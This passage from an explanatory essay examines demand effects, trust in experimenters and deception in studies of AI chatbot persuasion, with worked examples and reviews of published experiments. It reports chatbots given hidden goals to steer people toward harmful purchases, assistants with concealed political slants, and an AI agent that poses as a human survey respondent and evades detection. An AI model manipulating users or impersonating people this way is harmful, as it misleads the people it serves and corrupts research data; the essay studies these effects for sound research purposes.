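upper bound = treated mean under a positive cue − control mean under a negative cue

Here is an invented example with a persuasive conversation and a placebo conversation, showing average support for a policy afterwards:

| | Negative cue | Positive cue |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 52 | 56 |
| Placebo conversation | 44 | 47 |

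The lower bound is 52 − 47 = 5 and the upper bound is 56 − 44 = 12, so the effect lies between 5 and 12 points. The range is 7 points wide because the response to the cues is 4 points in the persuasive group and 3 in the placebo group. If nobody responds to the cues, the range shrinks to a single number. In a real study, sampling error would make the reported range somewhat wider.

Comparing people who received the same cue gives a narrower estimate of 8 under the negative cue (52 − 44) and 9 under the positive one (56 − 47). The shared cue is meant to give both groups the same belief about what the researchers want, so that the belief can't explain the difference between them. This removes the bias if the cue leaves participants certain what the researchers want and both groups respond to it equally. Otherwise it may only reduce the bias.

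When de Quidt and colleagues applied the bounds to their key-pressing task, pay increased effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 SD using the weak cues, and by between 0.23 and 1.21 SD using the strong ones. Pay clearly increased effort in both cases, but the strong cues leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

The bounds are valid only if, on average, a positive cue doesn't lower answers and a negative cue doesn't raise them. Some participants do the opposite of what a cue suggests, but the method can tolerate a few of them, such as the 5% in the repeated games. The more demanding assumption is that the cues are strong enough to push answers past the one people would give if they had no wish to please anybody. In the example, this means that the persuasive group's average without any demand must lie between 52 and 56.

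The range of 5 to 12 points can miss the true effect. Suppose the conversation has already convinced participants that the researchers want high ratings, and a short negative cue only partly undoes that impression. These participants' average would be 50 without demand, but the cue lowers it only to 52. If the placebo group's average would be 46 without demand, the true effect is 4 points, which is below the range.

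de Quidt and colleagues express the condition mathematically. A participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (certainly a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one), and 0 means no idea. Let *p* be how informative the participant thinks the study's own signals are, and *q* how informative they think the explicit cue is, both between 0 and 1. If the study hints at a high answer and the cue asks for a low one, the resulting belief is:

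belief = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the belief is 0.2 ÷ 0.76 = 0.26, so the participant still thinks the researchers want a high answer and the bound fails. With *q* = 0.8, the belief is −0.2 ÷ 0.52 = −0.38, and the bound holds. For the bound to hold, the cue must be at least as informative as everything else in the study combined. A far stronger cue also satisfies this condition, but it gives a range too wide to be useful.

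### Does this make AI persuasion results safe?

The near-zero demand effects found in online experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which people learn the hypothesis and then confirm it. Concluding that AI persuasion results are therefore safe assumes that a one-line cue is a fair stand-in for a conversation of about ten minutes, and that short survey experiments are a fair stand-in for chatbot studies, and neither assumption is obviously true.

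Participants can easily miss a line of text, as the political science surveys showed, but not ten minutes of argument. In the economic tasks, participants from a representative panel responded more strongly to the cues if they had passed an attention test. People who have to keep replying to a chatbot are presumably paying more attention than people who skim an introduction, so a larger share of them may notice which way the argument is going.

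In the usual AI persuasion study, it is also easier for participants to work out which answer would help the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson argue that survey participants rarely produce demand effects partly because they see only one version of the experiment and must imagine the other, which is hard. Participants in an AI persuasion study can tell which way to move their second rating without knowing that a placebo group exists. Their situation is closer to that of people given the economists' cues, which told them which way to move and had more effect.

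On the other hand, participants may not assume that the researchers share the chatbot's aim. One sentence from the researchers about what they expect could then be stronger evidence of what they want than the whole conversation. A study can check this by giving participants the negative cue and then asking which answer they think the researchers want. If most still say "higher", the cue was too weak to provide a bound.

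Nobody appears to have published an AI persuasion experiment that randomly tells some participants what result the researchers expect. Some researchers try to reduce demand without measuring it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), for example, avoided drawing attention to how its chatbots framed arguments about defence spending. However, participants still rated defence spending immediately before and after the chat, which was the most obvious cue.

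The nearest substitute comes from research on warning labels. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 points with a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, which is practically no difference. Another group also read which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

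Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants exactly which answer the chatbot was promoting, and this halved the shift in their answers. If participants had mainly moved their sliders to be helpful, the disclosure should have produced a bigger shift. The result is evidence against a large helpful demand effect, with one caveat. Participants were not told what the researchers wanted, so they may have taken the disclosure, like the AI literacy warning, as a sign that the researchers hoped to see resistance.

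The same experiment casts some doubt on whether a chatbot's aim is obvious to everyone without being told. When asked afterwards whether somebody had tried to persuade them, people who had read the full disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale. The disclosure would have made little difference if everyone had already understood this from the conversation.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* comes a little closer to isolating the cue. In its second experiment, 1,216 Americans received no warning, a general warning that AI can be biased and manipulative, or the general warning plus a statement of which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific warning by 3.5. If people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the specific warning should have reduced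 attitude change by less than the general one. The results show no sign of that, but they are too imprecise to rule out a difference of about three points between the two warnings in either direction.

These disclosure experiments also expose a problem with putting bounds on AI persuasion. The bounding procedure assumes that a cue changes only what people think the researchers want. But a cue such as "we expect this conversation to increase your support" also tells people that the conversation is meant to persuade them, and they may then examine the arguments more critically. Participants who read Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure reported arguing back in their heads more than the others did. A positive cue could therefore make the chatbot less persuasive and pull the upper bound below the effect it is meant to bound. One remedy would be to give the cue after the conversation, just before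 the final rating, when it can still affect the answer but not how people read the arguments.

Such an experiment would be feasible. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 SD between two cue groups, it would need about 930 people per group, or about 3,700 for the four groups in the table above. The three British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had more than ten times as many participants. Until someone runs it, the evidence makes it unlikely that demand explains all of a large shift produced by a chatbot, but can't rule out that it explains part of the shift.

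### When the participant is an AI agent

All of these measurements rely on the participants being people. de Quidt and colleagues collected their data in 2016 and 2017, and Mummolo and Peterson finished collecting theirs in April 2018, years before anyone could have a chatbot fill in a survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a synthetic respondent, an AI agent that fills in surveys on its own while posing as a person. The agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

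That is a demand effect without the obstacles that usually limit it in people. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants were too inattentive to absorb a hypothesis they had just read, whereas a language model processes every line. An agent can also remember its first rating exactly and adjust the second by a believable amount. In people, one of the three conditions for a demand effect is the wish to help. In an agent, the instructions somebody gives it take the place of that wish, or perhaps training does, if it rewards the model for giving people what they seem to want.

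Even a few agents in a sample could inflate the measured effect. Suppose 5% of participants are agents, and each raises its rating by 40 points after a persuasive conversation and by nothing after a placebo. They add two points to the measured effect, even if the chatbot persuades no humans. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only the agents in the persuasive group have an argument to agree with.

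The usual checks may not catch AI agents. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants what they would change about the world and had a language model judge whether the reply was coherent, a method they took from Hackenburg and colleagues. The check removed 56 people. It is a sensible way to catch someone typing gibberish, but an AI agent can easily write a coherent paragraph. The agent Westwood built answered like a human and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

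Evidence that an agent can pass as a participant doesn't show how many are doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate several different risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of the critics works for Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the study, but an outside specialist in survey integrity called the analysis rigorous. The Association for Psychological Science describes work by a researcher named Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries with limited English who were answering surveys for money.

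Fraudulent participants who barely understand the questions are unlikely to guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it. They mostly add noise, which tends to make persuasion look weaker than it is. If capable AI agents replaced them, the data would look cleaner, but the results would shift towards whatever the researchers seemed to expect.

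## Trust in the experimenters

A participant can answer every question honestly and still give a misleading picture of how persuasive a chatbot would be outside the study. Suppose someone reads the chatbot's figures on net zero, thinks a university is unlikely to supply a chatbot that makes up numbers, and raises their support from 40 to 50. They have changed their mind and would say the same to a friend. But they did so partly because they trusted the university, and they would not have that reason to believe a chatbot on an unfamiliar website.

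Trust in the experimenters is a participant's belief that researchers would not mislead or harm them. Here, the participant has extended that trust to the chatbot the researchers supplied. This differs from demand because the participant doesn't need to guess, or care, which answer the researchers hope for. The participant's rating is accurate, but generalising from it beyond the experiment is an error.

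In the invented nine-point study, five points came from the chatbot's evidence. Suppose participants accepted 80% of its factual claims, but would accept only 50% of the same claims from a chatbot of unknown origin. If people move in proportion to the claims they accept, then:

effect outside = effect in the study × (share accepted outside ÷ share accepted in the study)

This gives 5 × (50 ÷ 80), or about 3.1 points. The placebo conversation doesn't correct for the difference, because it makes no claims about carbon emissions. Anonymity doesn't correct for it either, because the answers are already honest. Participants might even report the same five points in a survey a month later, which would be evidence against a passing wish to please the researchers, but not against misplaced trust.

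### Snakes, acid and electric shocks

The psychologists Rowland and Young had concluded that hypnosis could make people reach for venomous snakes and throw acid at an assistant. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, tested whether people would do these things in an experiment without being hypnotised. At the University of Sydney in 1960, they asked participants to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia. Glass that participants couldn't see stopped their hands. They then asked participants to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, after watching the acid eat into it for a minute. Finally, the researchers secretly swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid and asked participants to throw it in an assistant's face.

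Five of six hypnotised participants did all three tasks, as did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending. Another six were awake, and the experimenter acted as if he took their compliance for granted. Five of them did both acid tasks, though two of those five refused to reach for the snake. With a further six, the experimenter's manner suggested that he expected them to refuse. Three still reached for the snake, but only one did the acid tasks.

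The difference between those last two groups looks like a demand effect. The evidence for trust comes from the interviews afterwards, in which nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some supposed that somebody had removed the snake's venom or fangs, others that the liquid wasn't really acid or that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion produced by mirrors. They mostly guessed the wrong precautions, but were right that the researchers had taken some.

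Orne and Evans also showed the tasks to colleagues on the teaching staff, and none of them would even take the coin. These colleagues were not participants, so they lacked the relationship with the experimenter that made the requests seem safe. However, the experimenter's manner also suggested that they should refuse, so the comparison does not separate the effect of trust from that of demand.

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, used the same reasoning against Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants that he was studying punishment and memory, and had them give what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, to a man who was secretly working with him. When the man was in another room and banged on the wall, about two-thirds of participants continued to 450 volts. Milgram attributed this to obedience,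 but Orne and Charles Holland replied that participants could infer from the experimenter's calm that nobody was being hurt. They compared the situation to a magic show in which one volunteer releases a guillotine blade over another's neck. The volunteer may laugh nervously but pulls the lever, knowing that the other person won't be hurt.

Holland had run his own version of the experiment and questioned participants carefully afterwards. Three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception. He told a separate group beforehand that the shocks were only a tenth of the marked strength. They obeyed about as often as the others and seemed just as anxious, and an experimenter who didn't know which participants had been told this could not pick them out. Experimenters therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a participant thinks the harm is real.

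Milgram answered in 1972 that most of his participants had believed the shocks were real. In a questionnaire he sent them afterwards, 56% said they had fully believed it, and another 24% had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. Much of the gap between his figures and Holland's may come from how each man asked. Participants who want the study to succeed may keep quiet about their suspicions, as Orne and Holland argued, while a persistent interviewer can draw out suspicions that people didn't have at the time. Charles Sheridan and Richard King tested this in 1972 by having students give real shocks to a puppy, and 20 of 26 went to the top of the scale. But Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) recovered an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, which showed that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average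 than those who didn't. Disbelief seems to have increased obedience, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

Orne and Holland argued more broadly that participants know researchers are not allowed to seriously harm anyone, so a request to do something that looks harmful is itself a sign that it is safe. A participant whose chatbot recommends a bad investment could likewise infer that following the advice is safe.

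### Bad advice that costs nothing

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants could steer 233 people towards harmful choices. Some participants faced three shopping decisions, about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for clothes. Others faced three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful tracker showed signs of being an online scam, and another had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

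The neutral assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants changed their preferred option for the worse or for the better. A change for the worse includes moving from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
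|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: change for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: change for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: change for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: change for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% where the results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%, but the pattern is the same either way.

These are large differences, and nobody stood to lose anything. Participants earned 80 yuan, about £8, for roughly an hour. The top 10% received another 20 yuan for the quality of their conversations and for finishing on time, not for choosing well. In each scenario, they chose for an imaginary user with a budget and a list of requirements. The products had no brand names, so participants could not rely on a seller's reputation as they might in a shop.

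The neutral assistant is a good check on whether the advice made a difference, but it doesn't remove the effect of trust. Someone who trusts the researchers' assistant will follow good advice from the neutral one and bad advice from the other two, so trust widens the gap between the groups. If half as many people in every group had followed their assistant, the part of the gap that comes from following advice would have been half as wide.

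Sabour and colleagues suggest that people did worse on the shopping decisions because they trusted the AI's apparent objectivity too much, but trust in the researchers would produce the same results. The instructions described the study as an investigation of personalised AI-assisted decision-making, wording chosen to avoid demand characteristics. That wording may well have reduced demand effects, but it also gave participants a reason to assume that the assistant was meant to help them. Participants who reported more trust in AI before the study did make slightly more harmful shopping choices, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The team acknowledges that participants' awareness of being in an experiment may have affected how they rated the options and interacted with the assistant.

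The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were much larger, with 10,101 people in nine studies across Britain, the United States and India. Participants also appeared to have money at stake. In the American finance study, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and the chatbot argued for one of the two. They could then keep a $1 bonus or invest it in the split they had chosen. They believed a replay of past markets would double the money, leave it unchanged or halve it, but no replay took place. The most anyone could expect to lose was 50 cents. In the health studies, participants could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of an invented food supplement. In the policy studies, they could donate from a bonus of $3, or a similar sum in local currency, to an invented non-profit organisation. The software kept them from leaving the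 browser window, so they couldn't look the organisation up.

In the finance studies, people who talked to the chatbot were more likely to commit money than people who read cards. In the policy studies, they were more willing to sign a petition but not reliably more willing to donate. In the health studies, the chatbot had no reliable effect on either action participants could take. Trust alone does not easily explain the difference between finance and health, because choosing an imaginary supplement was about as safe as choosing an imaginary fund. The team offers two other explanations. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of its built-in safeguards, and the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

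The cards make this a fairer comparison than a placebo would. They favoured one side, as the chatbot did, and they reached participants through the same researchers, so people in both groups had some reason to believe what they read. But the researchers attributed the cards to outsiders such as financial analysts, while they introduced the finance and health chatbots as part of a new platform that participants were helping to test. Participants might have assumed that a company had checked the product before letting the public try it, or they might equally have taken "beta test" as a warning that it still had faults.

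Akbulut and colleagues accept that their participants faced no real-world harm, and argue that causing any would be indefensible. Most participants could probably work out that they would not be harmed. The finance result is good evidence that a chatbot can steer people when they are risking a small sum at most, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with their savings.

### Making the chatbot less credible

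If a chatbot persuades people partly because they find it credible, then making it seem less credible should make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same message plus details of political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

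On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no message, by 0.93 among those who read the shorter message and by 0.86 among those who read the longer one. The longer message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). Participants who read it also wrote more and argued more in the chat, so they differed in how they behaved during the conversation as well as in their final ratings.

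A fourth group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The warning had no detectable effect, although the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 17%. A vague caution seems to have much less effect than a reason to think the chatbot is on the other side.

The warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* was also general, but it worked. It told participants that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and this focus on motive may be why it succeeded where the caution about bias failed. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Reed Orchinik and David Rand estimated that their warnings cut attitude change by 48%, a figure that averages the percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction in scale points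 was 2.1, about a quarter of the typical 8.4-point shift without a warning. Some of that shift may not be persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a question.

General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could easily be chance. So the warning more likely made participants question this particular chatbot's honesty than turned them against AI in general. Many must otherwise have taken that honesty for granted.

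Both experiments show that credibility contributes a good deal to persuasion, but not how much of that credibility came from the study. People also trust chatbots at home, and DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that they would be talking to ChatGPT, which many already knew. Any credibility the name carries would exist outside the study too. The warnings presumably worked in part because participants trusted the researchers who gave them. Like other warnings, they may also have led participants to think that resistance was the right answer.

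To isolate the credibility lent by the setting, researchers would have to give people the same chatbot and vary who appeared to have supplied it, which neither experiment did. The closest evidence is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, in which a chatbot presented as outreach from a political campaign still changed people's answers. A chatbot evidently doesn't have to seem to speak for a university to have this effect. But the participants also knew that researchers were running the study, and may have assumed that somebody had checked what the "campaign" was allowed to claim.

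In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model that either had instructions to argue for one side or answered as it normally would. The instructed models shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to the uninstructed ones. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the team had said in advance would matter. The same researchers supplied all of the models, so their backing was not enough to change minds without one-sided arguments, though it could still have made those arguments more effective.

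The team also expected the effect to depend on how familiar people were with language models, but it didn't. If participants trusted the AI because of the experimental setting, those with no experience of chatbots should have relied on the setting most, and perhaps changed their views most. The result is slight evidence against a large role for the setting, because familiarity is a poor substitute for trust. Some people may use a chatbot every day because they trust it, while others may have learned from daily use how often it is wrong. Results from direct measures of trust in AI are mixed. Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found that prior trust made no clear difference to how well their bias messages worked. All of these questions concern AI, and a participant could distrust AI in general but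 still trust a university to have picked a decent one.

### Participants who expect a trick

Trust in the experimenters combines the belief that researchers won't harm participants with the belief that they won't mislead them. People can easily hold one without the other. Orne and Holland thought that participants were confident of their safety but had "learned to distrust" experimenters about a study's purpose.

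A suspicious participant may be harder to persuade than the same person would be at home. Someone who asks their usual chatbot about carbon taxes has little reason to suspect a hidden purpose, especially if they have come to trust it over weeks of use. Participants in a study often wonder what is being tested. People who come back after a debriefing, as many did in the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, have more reason than most to be on their guard. If suspicion meant that people accepted only 40% of the chatbot's claims in the invented study, and they would accept 50% elsewhere, the five-point effect would become 6.25 points outside the study, and the experiment would have understated the danger.

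Some participants do suspect the assistant of ulterior motives. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about this, but 13% of the shoppers with the hidden-goal assistant brought it up themselves, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics and none of those with the neutral one. We don't know how many would have noticed the same signs on a real shopping site. Most participants in all three groups still described their assistant as helpful.

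Suspicion can make participants harder to persuade, and a sense of safety can make them easier to persuade. Which matters more depends on what the researchers measure. In studies of policy opinions, the result depends mainly on whether participants believe the chatbot's claims. They may believe them too readily because a university is involved, or too reluctantly because they are looking for the catch, so the bias could go either way. The same is true when a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory. In studies of choices about money or health, suspicion is less likely to stop participants from going along with the chatbot. A participant who has seen through it can still rate a dubious fitness tracker highly out of curiosity, because nobody will charge them for it. These studies are therefore more likely to overstate the chatbot's influence.

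## Cover stories, suspicion and consent

Psychologists have long tried to prevent demand effects by hiding a study's purpose from participants. Researchers can leave the purpose out, give a false one, or lie about who or what the participant is talking to. AI persuasion researchers have done all three, and one team also hid that there was a study.

### Three kinds of concealment

A cue causes a demand effect only if a participant notices it, wants to act on it and is able to. Concealment works mostly by stopping participants from noticing the cue.

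The mildest kind of cover story leaves out the study's purpose. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants learned beforehand that they might talk to an AI model, but not that it would try to persuade them. This removes cues that would otherwise come before the chat, but leaves those in the procedure, where a one-sided conversation comes between two identical sets of ratings.

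A false purpose does more, because curious people who have been given an explanation have less reason to look for one. In the invented nine-point study, 60% of participants noticed which answer the researchers seemed to want, and half of those wanted to give it and shifted their responses ten points toward it, which added three points to the average effect. If a good cover story cut the 60% to 20%, this would add only 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 point, and the measured effect would fall from nine points to seven.

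But a false purpose can also create demand characteristics. People who think they are testing a new AI platform, as in the finance and health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, might take its advice to make the platform look good. A safer cover story would ask people to help with something the researchers don't analyse, such as judging whether the text is easy to read.

A false story doesn't always affect the results, even when people believe it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary computer mouse, which was described differently in each of three rounds. In one round, the students thought that predictive AI was correcting their hand movements, and in another that a sensor was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. The researchers staged a setup error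 to make the AI seem real. The students expected to do better with AI, but neither their performance nor their later ratings of workload and usability improved. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects, and clicking on targets leaves less room for interpretation than rating a policy.

Researchers can instead lie to participants about who is talking. If participants think the arguments come from another participant, they still notice which side that person is on, but they have little reason to treat it as a sign of what the researchers want or expect to find. However, people may be more polite to a person than to a machine, or more determined to win the argument.

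With any of these methods, participants can still move a slider if they want to, and knowing that they are in a study still gives them a general wish to help.

### Telling participants that the chatbot is human

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

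Tomaino, who studies marketing at the University of Florida, traces this to what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing with something that can't change its mind seems pointless, so people argued less, and Tomaino thinks this left them more open to the other side.

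Since the same model wrote the replies under both descriptions, the difference must start with what participants believed. But demand could also produce it. Someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot, and finds it disagreeing with them, can guess that the study is about AI persuasion more easily than someone who thinks they are talking to another participant. A helpful person who had guessed the purpose would argue less and report a bigger change of mind, which is the pattern Tomaino found. Persuasion could also cause people to argue less, because people who are coming round to a view have less to say against it. Randomly asking some participants to argue back would help separate these explanations.

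The finding also limits what a cover story about identity can achieve. Suppose researchers tell half their participants that the chatbot is human, find less persuasion in that half, and treat the difference as the demand effect. If Tomaino is right, part of the difference arises because people argue more with humans, so the cover story would have changed how persuasive the conversation was as well as removing a cue.

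Other studies have found that the label matters less. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign experiment, support rose by almost the same amount with and without an AI label. In the debunking study described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, presenting the chatbot as a human expert made no difference.

A label can also fail because people overlook it or don't believe it. In a German experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, only about 42% of people who read a text labelled as AI-written recalled any mention of a source. Participants would find it harder to overlook being told who they are chatting with, but they might well doubt it. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, about 75% of people who debated GPT-4 correctly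 guessed that their opponent was an AI.

Disbelief makes the effect of a label look smaller than it is. If 40% of the people told "human" don't believe it, and respond as they would to an AI, a true difference of five points between the groups shrinks to 0.6 × 5 = 3. Comparing people by what they believed doesn't reliably show the effect of the belief either, because the belief isn't randomly assigned. In the GPT-4 debates, people who thought they were facing an AI changed their opinions more, but some might have decided their opponent was an AI because they had lost the argument and found it more comfortable to think they lost to a machine.

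### Assistants with a hidden slant

An early experiment hid the persuasion inside a writing task. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one answer as they typed. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later attitude survey.

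The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because participants were working on a task and the arguments came as help with it, so they had less reason to suspect persuasion than people whose chatbot argues with them for nine minutes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by members of the same team, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

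Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, extended the idea from writing suggestions to free conversation. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific and told them only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks. Each person got a neutral, liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5. The slant came from a hidden instruction attached to every message. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, quotes one such instruction, "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat".

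In one task, participants had to learn about obscure political topics, including covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it and submitted a final one.

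The biased chatbots shifted people's answers in both tasks, often against their own party's position, though not on every topic. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

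About 54% of the people given a biased chatbot identified it as biased afterwards, which allows a rough test for demand effects. People who don't notice a slant can't use it to work out what the researchers want, so if demand caused the shift, it should be larger among those who noticed. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference, which is some evidence against a large demand effect. But they warn that the comparison had little statistical power and that noticing was itself a result of the conversation. Noticing a slant may also make people discount the arguments, which would offset some of the extra demand effect.

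Hiding the slant also left one cue in place. Participants who received feedback on a budget and then had to submit it again could infer that they were supposed to change something, and the biased chatbots suggested what to change.

### Asking participants what they suspected

A suspicion probe is a set of questions at the end of a study that ask participants what they thought it was about. Researchers often move from broad questions to narrow ones and then reveal the deception, a procedure called funnel debriefing. After participants chat with an AI presented as another participant, for example, researchers might ask what the study was about, then whether anything seemed odd, and only then whether the other participant seemed real.

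Question order matters because a narrow question can create the suspicion it is meant to detect. Staats raised this objection to the 17-item questionnaire in the old dispute about conditioned attitudes. Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether the model was biased, so some of their 54% may not have considered bias until they read the question.

Participants also hide their suspicions so as not to spoil the data, and the experimenter, who doesn't want to lose a participant, may not press them. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". Someone working through Prolific may also keep quiet because they worry about getting paid or just want to finish. For *Assessing the adequacy of postexperimental inquiries in deception research* (2012), Blackhart and colleagues had an accomplice tell participants about the deception in advance, and many didn't admit this when the researchers asked later. A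 low rate of reported suspicion therefore doesn't mean the cover story worked.

A common response to suspicion is to drop the people who report it, but this can introduce a new bias. Suppose that half the participants are trusting people whom the chatbot moves by 12 points, and the other half are sceptics whom it moves by 4. The true average is 8. After the persuasive conversation, 60% of the sceptics report suspicion and none of the trusting people do. In the placebo group, nobody becomes suspicious and nobody's rating moves. Once the researchers have dropped the suspicious people, every 100 participants in the persuasive group become 50 trusting people and 20 sceptics:

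estimated effect = (50 × 12 + 20 × 4) ÷ 70 = 9.7 points

The estimate is 1.7 points too high, even though everyone answered honestly, because the researchers removed sceptics from only one of two groups that were alike when the study began. If the people who saw through the study were mainly those whose views the chatbot changed most, dropping them would make the estimate too low instead.

It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the suspicion rate for each group. Researchers can still exclude people based on something measured before the conversation, such as how many AI studies they have already taken part in, because the conversation can't have affected it.

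### What deception costs

Experimental economists generally refuse to lie to participants, and their journals often reject studies that do. The economists worry that when one team lies, participants stop believing everyone else's instructions. Psychologists are more willing to deceive, but the two fields disagree less than this suggests, because the economist John Hey and others distinguish between not telling participants something and telling them something false. Many economists accept leaving out a study's purpose but not pretending that a chatbot is a person.

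The evidence on whether deception spoils participant pools is mixed. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants in one study, told them so, and then invited them to another. They report that the deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. In *Much Ado About Deception* (2012), Barrera and Simpson found no damage to the validity of later results, either among people whom researchers had deceived directly or among people who had only learned that deception happens.

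Together, the two papers suggest that a single deception does limited harm. The harm may be greater in online pools, because many research teams share the same participants. The more often people learn in a debriefing that "another participant" was really a language model, the fewer will believe the next team that tells them they are talking to a person, even when it is true.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception when the value of the study justifies it and no honest method is feasible. It requires researchers to explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. US federal rules exempt some brief, harmless experiments from full ethics review, but a deceptive study qualifies only if participants agree beforehand to being unaware of or misled about its nature or purpose. Fisher and colleagues received this type of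 exemption. They told participants about the possible bias afterwards and offered them the chance to withdraw, but nobody did.

The misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene argue that some of this deception is unavoidable because people respond differently when they know that information might mislead them. But they also say researchers must tell participants at the start that they are in a study, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

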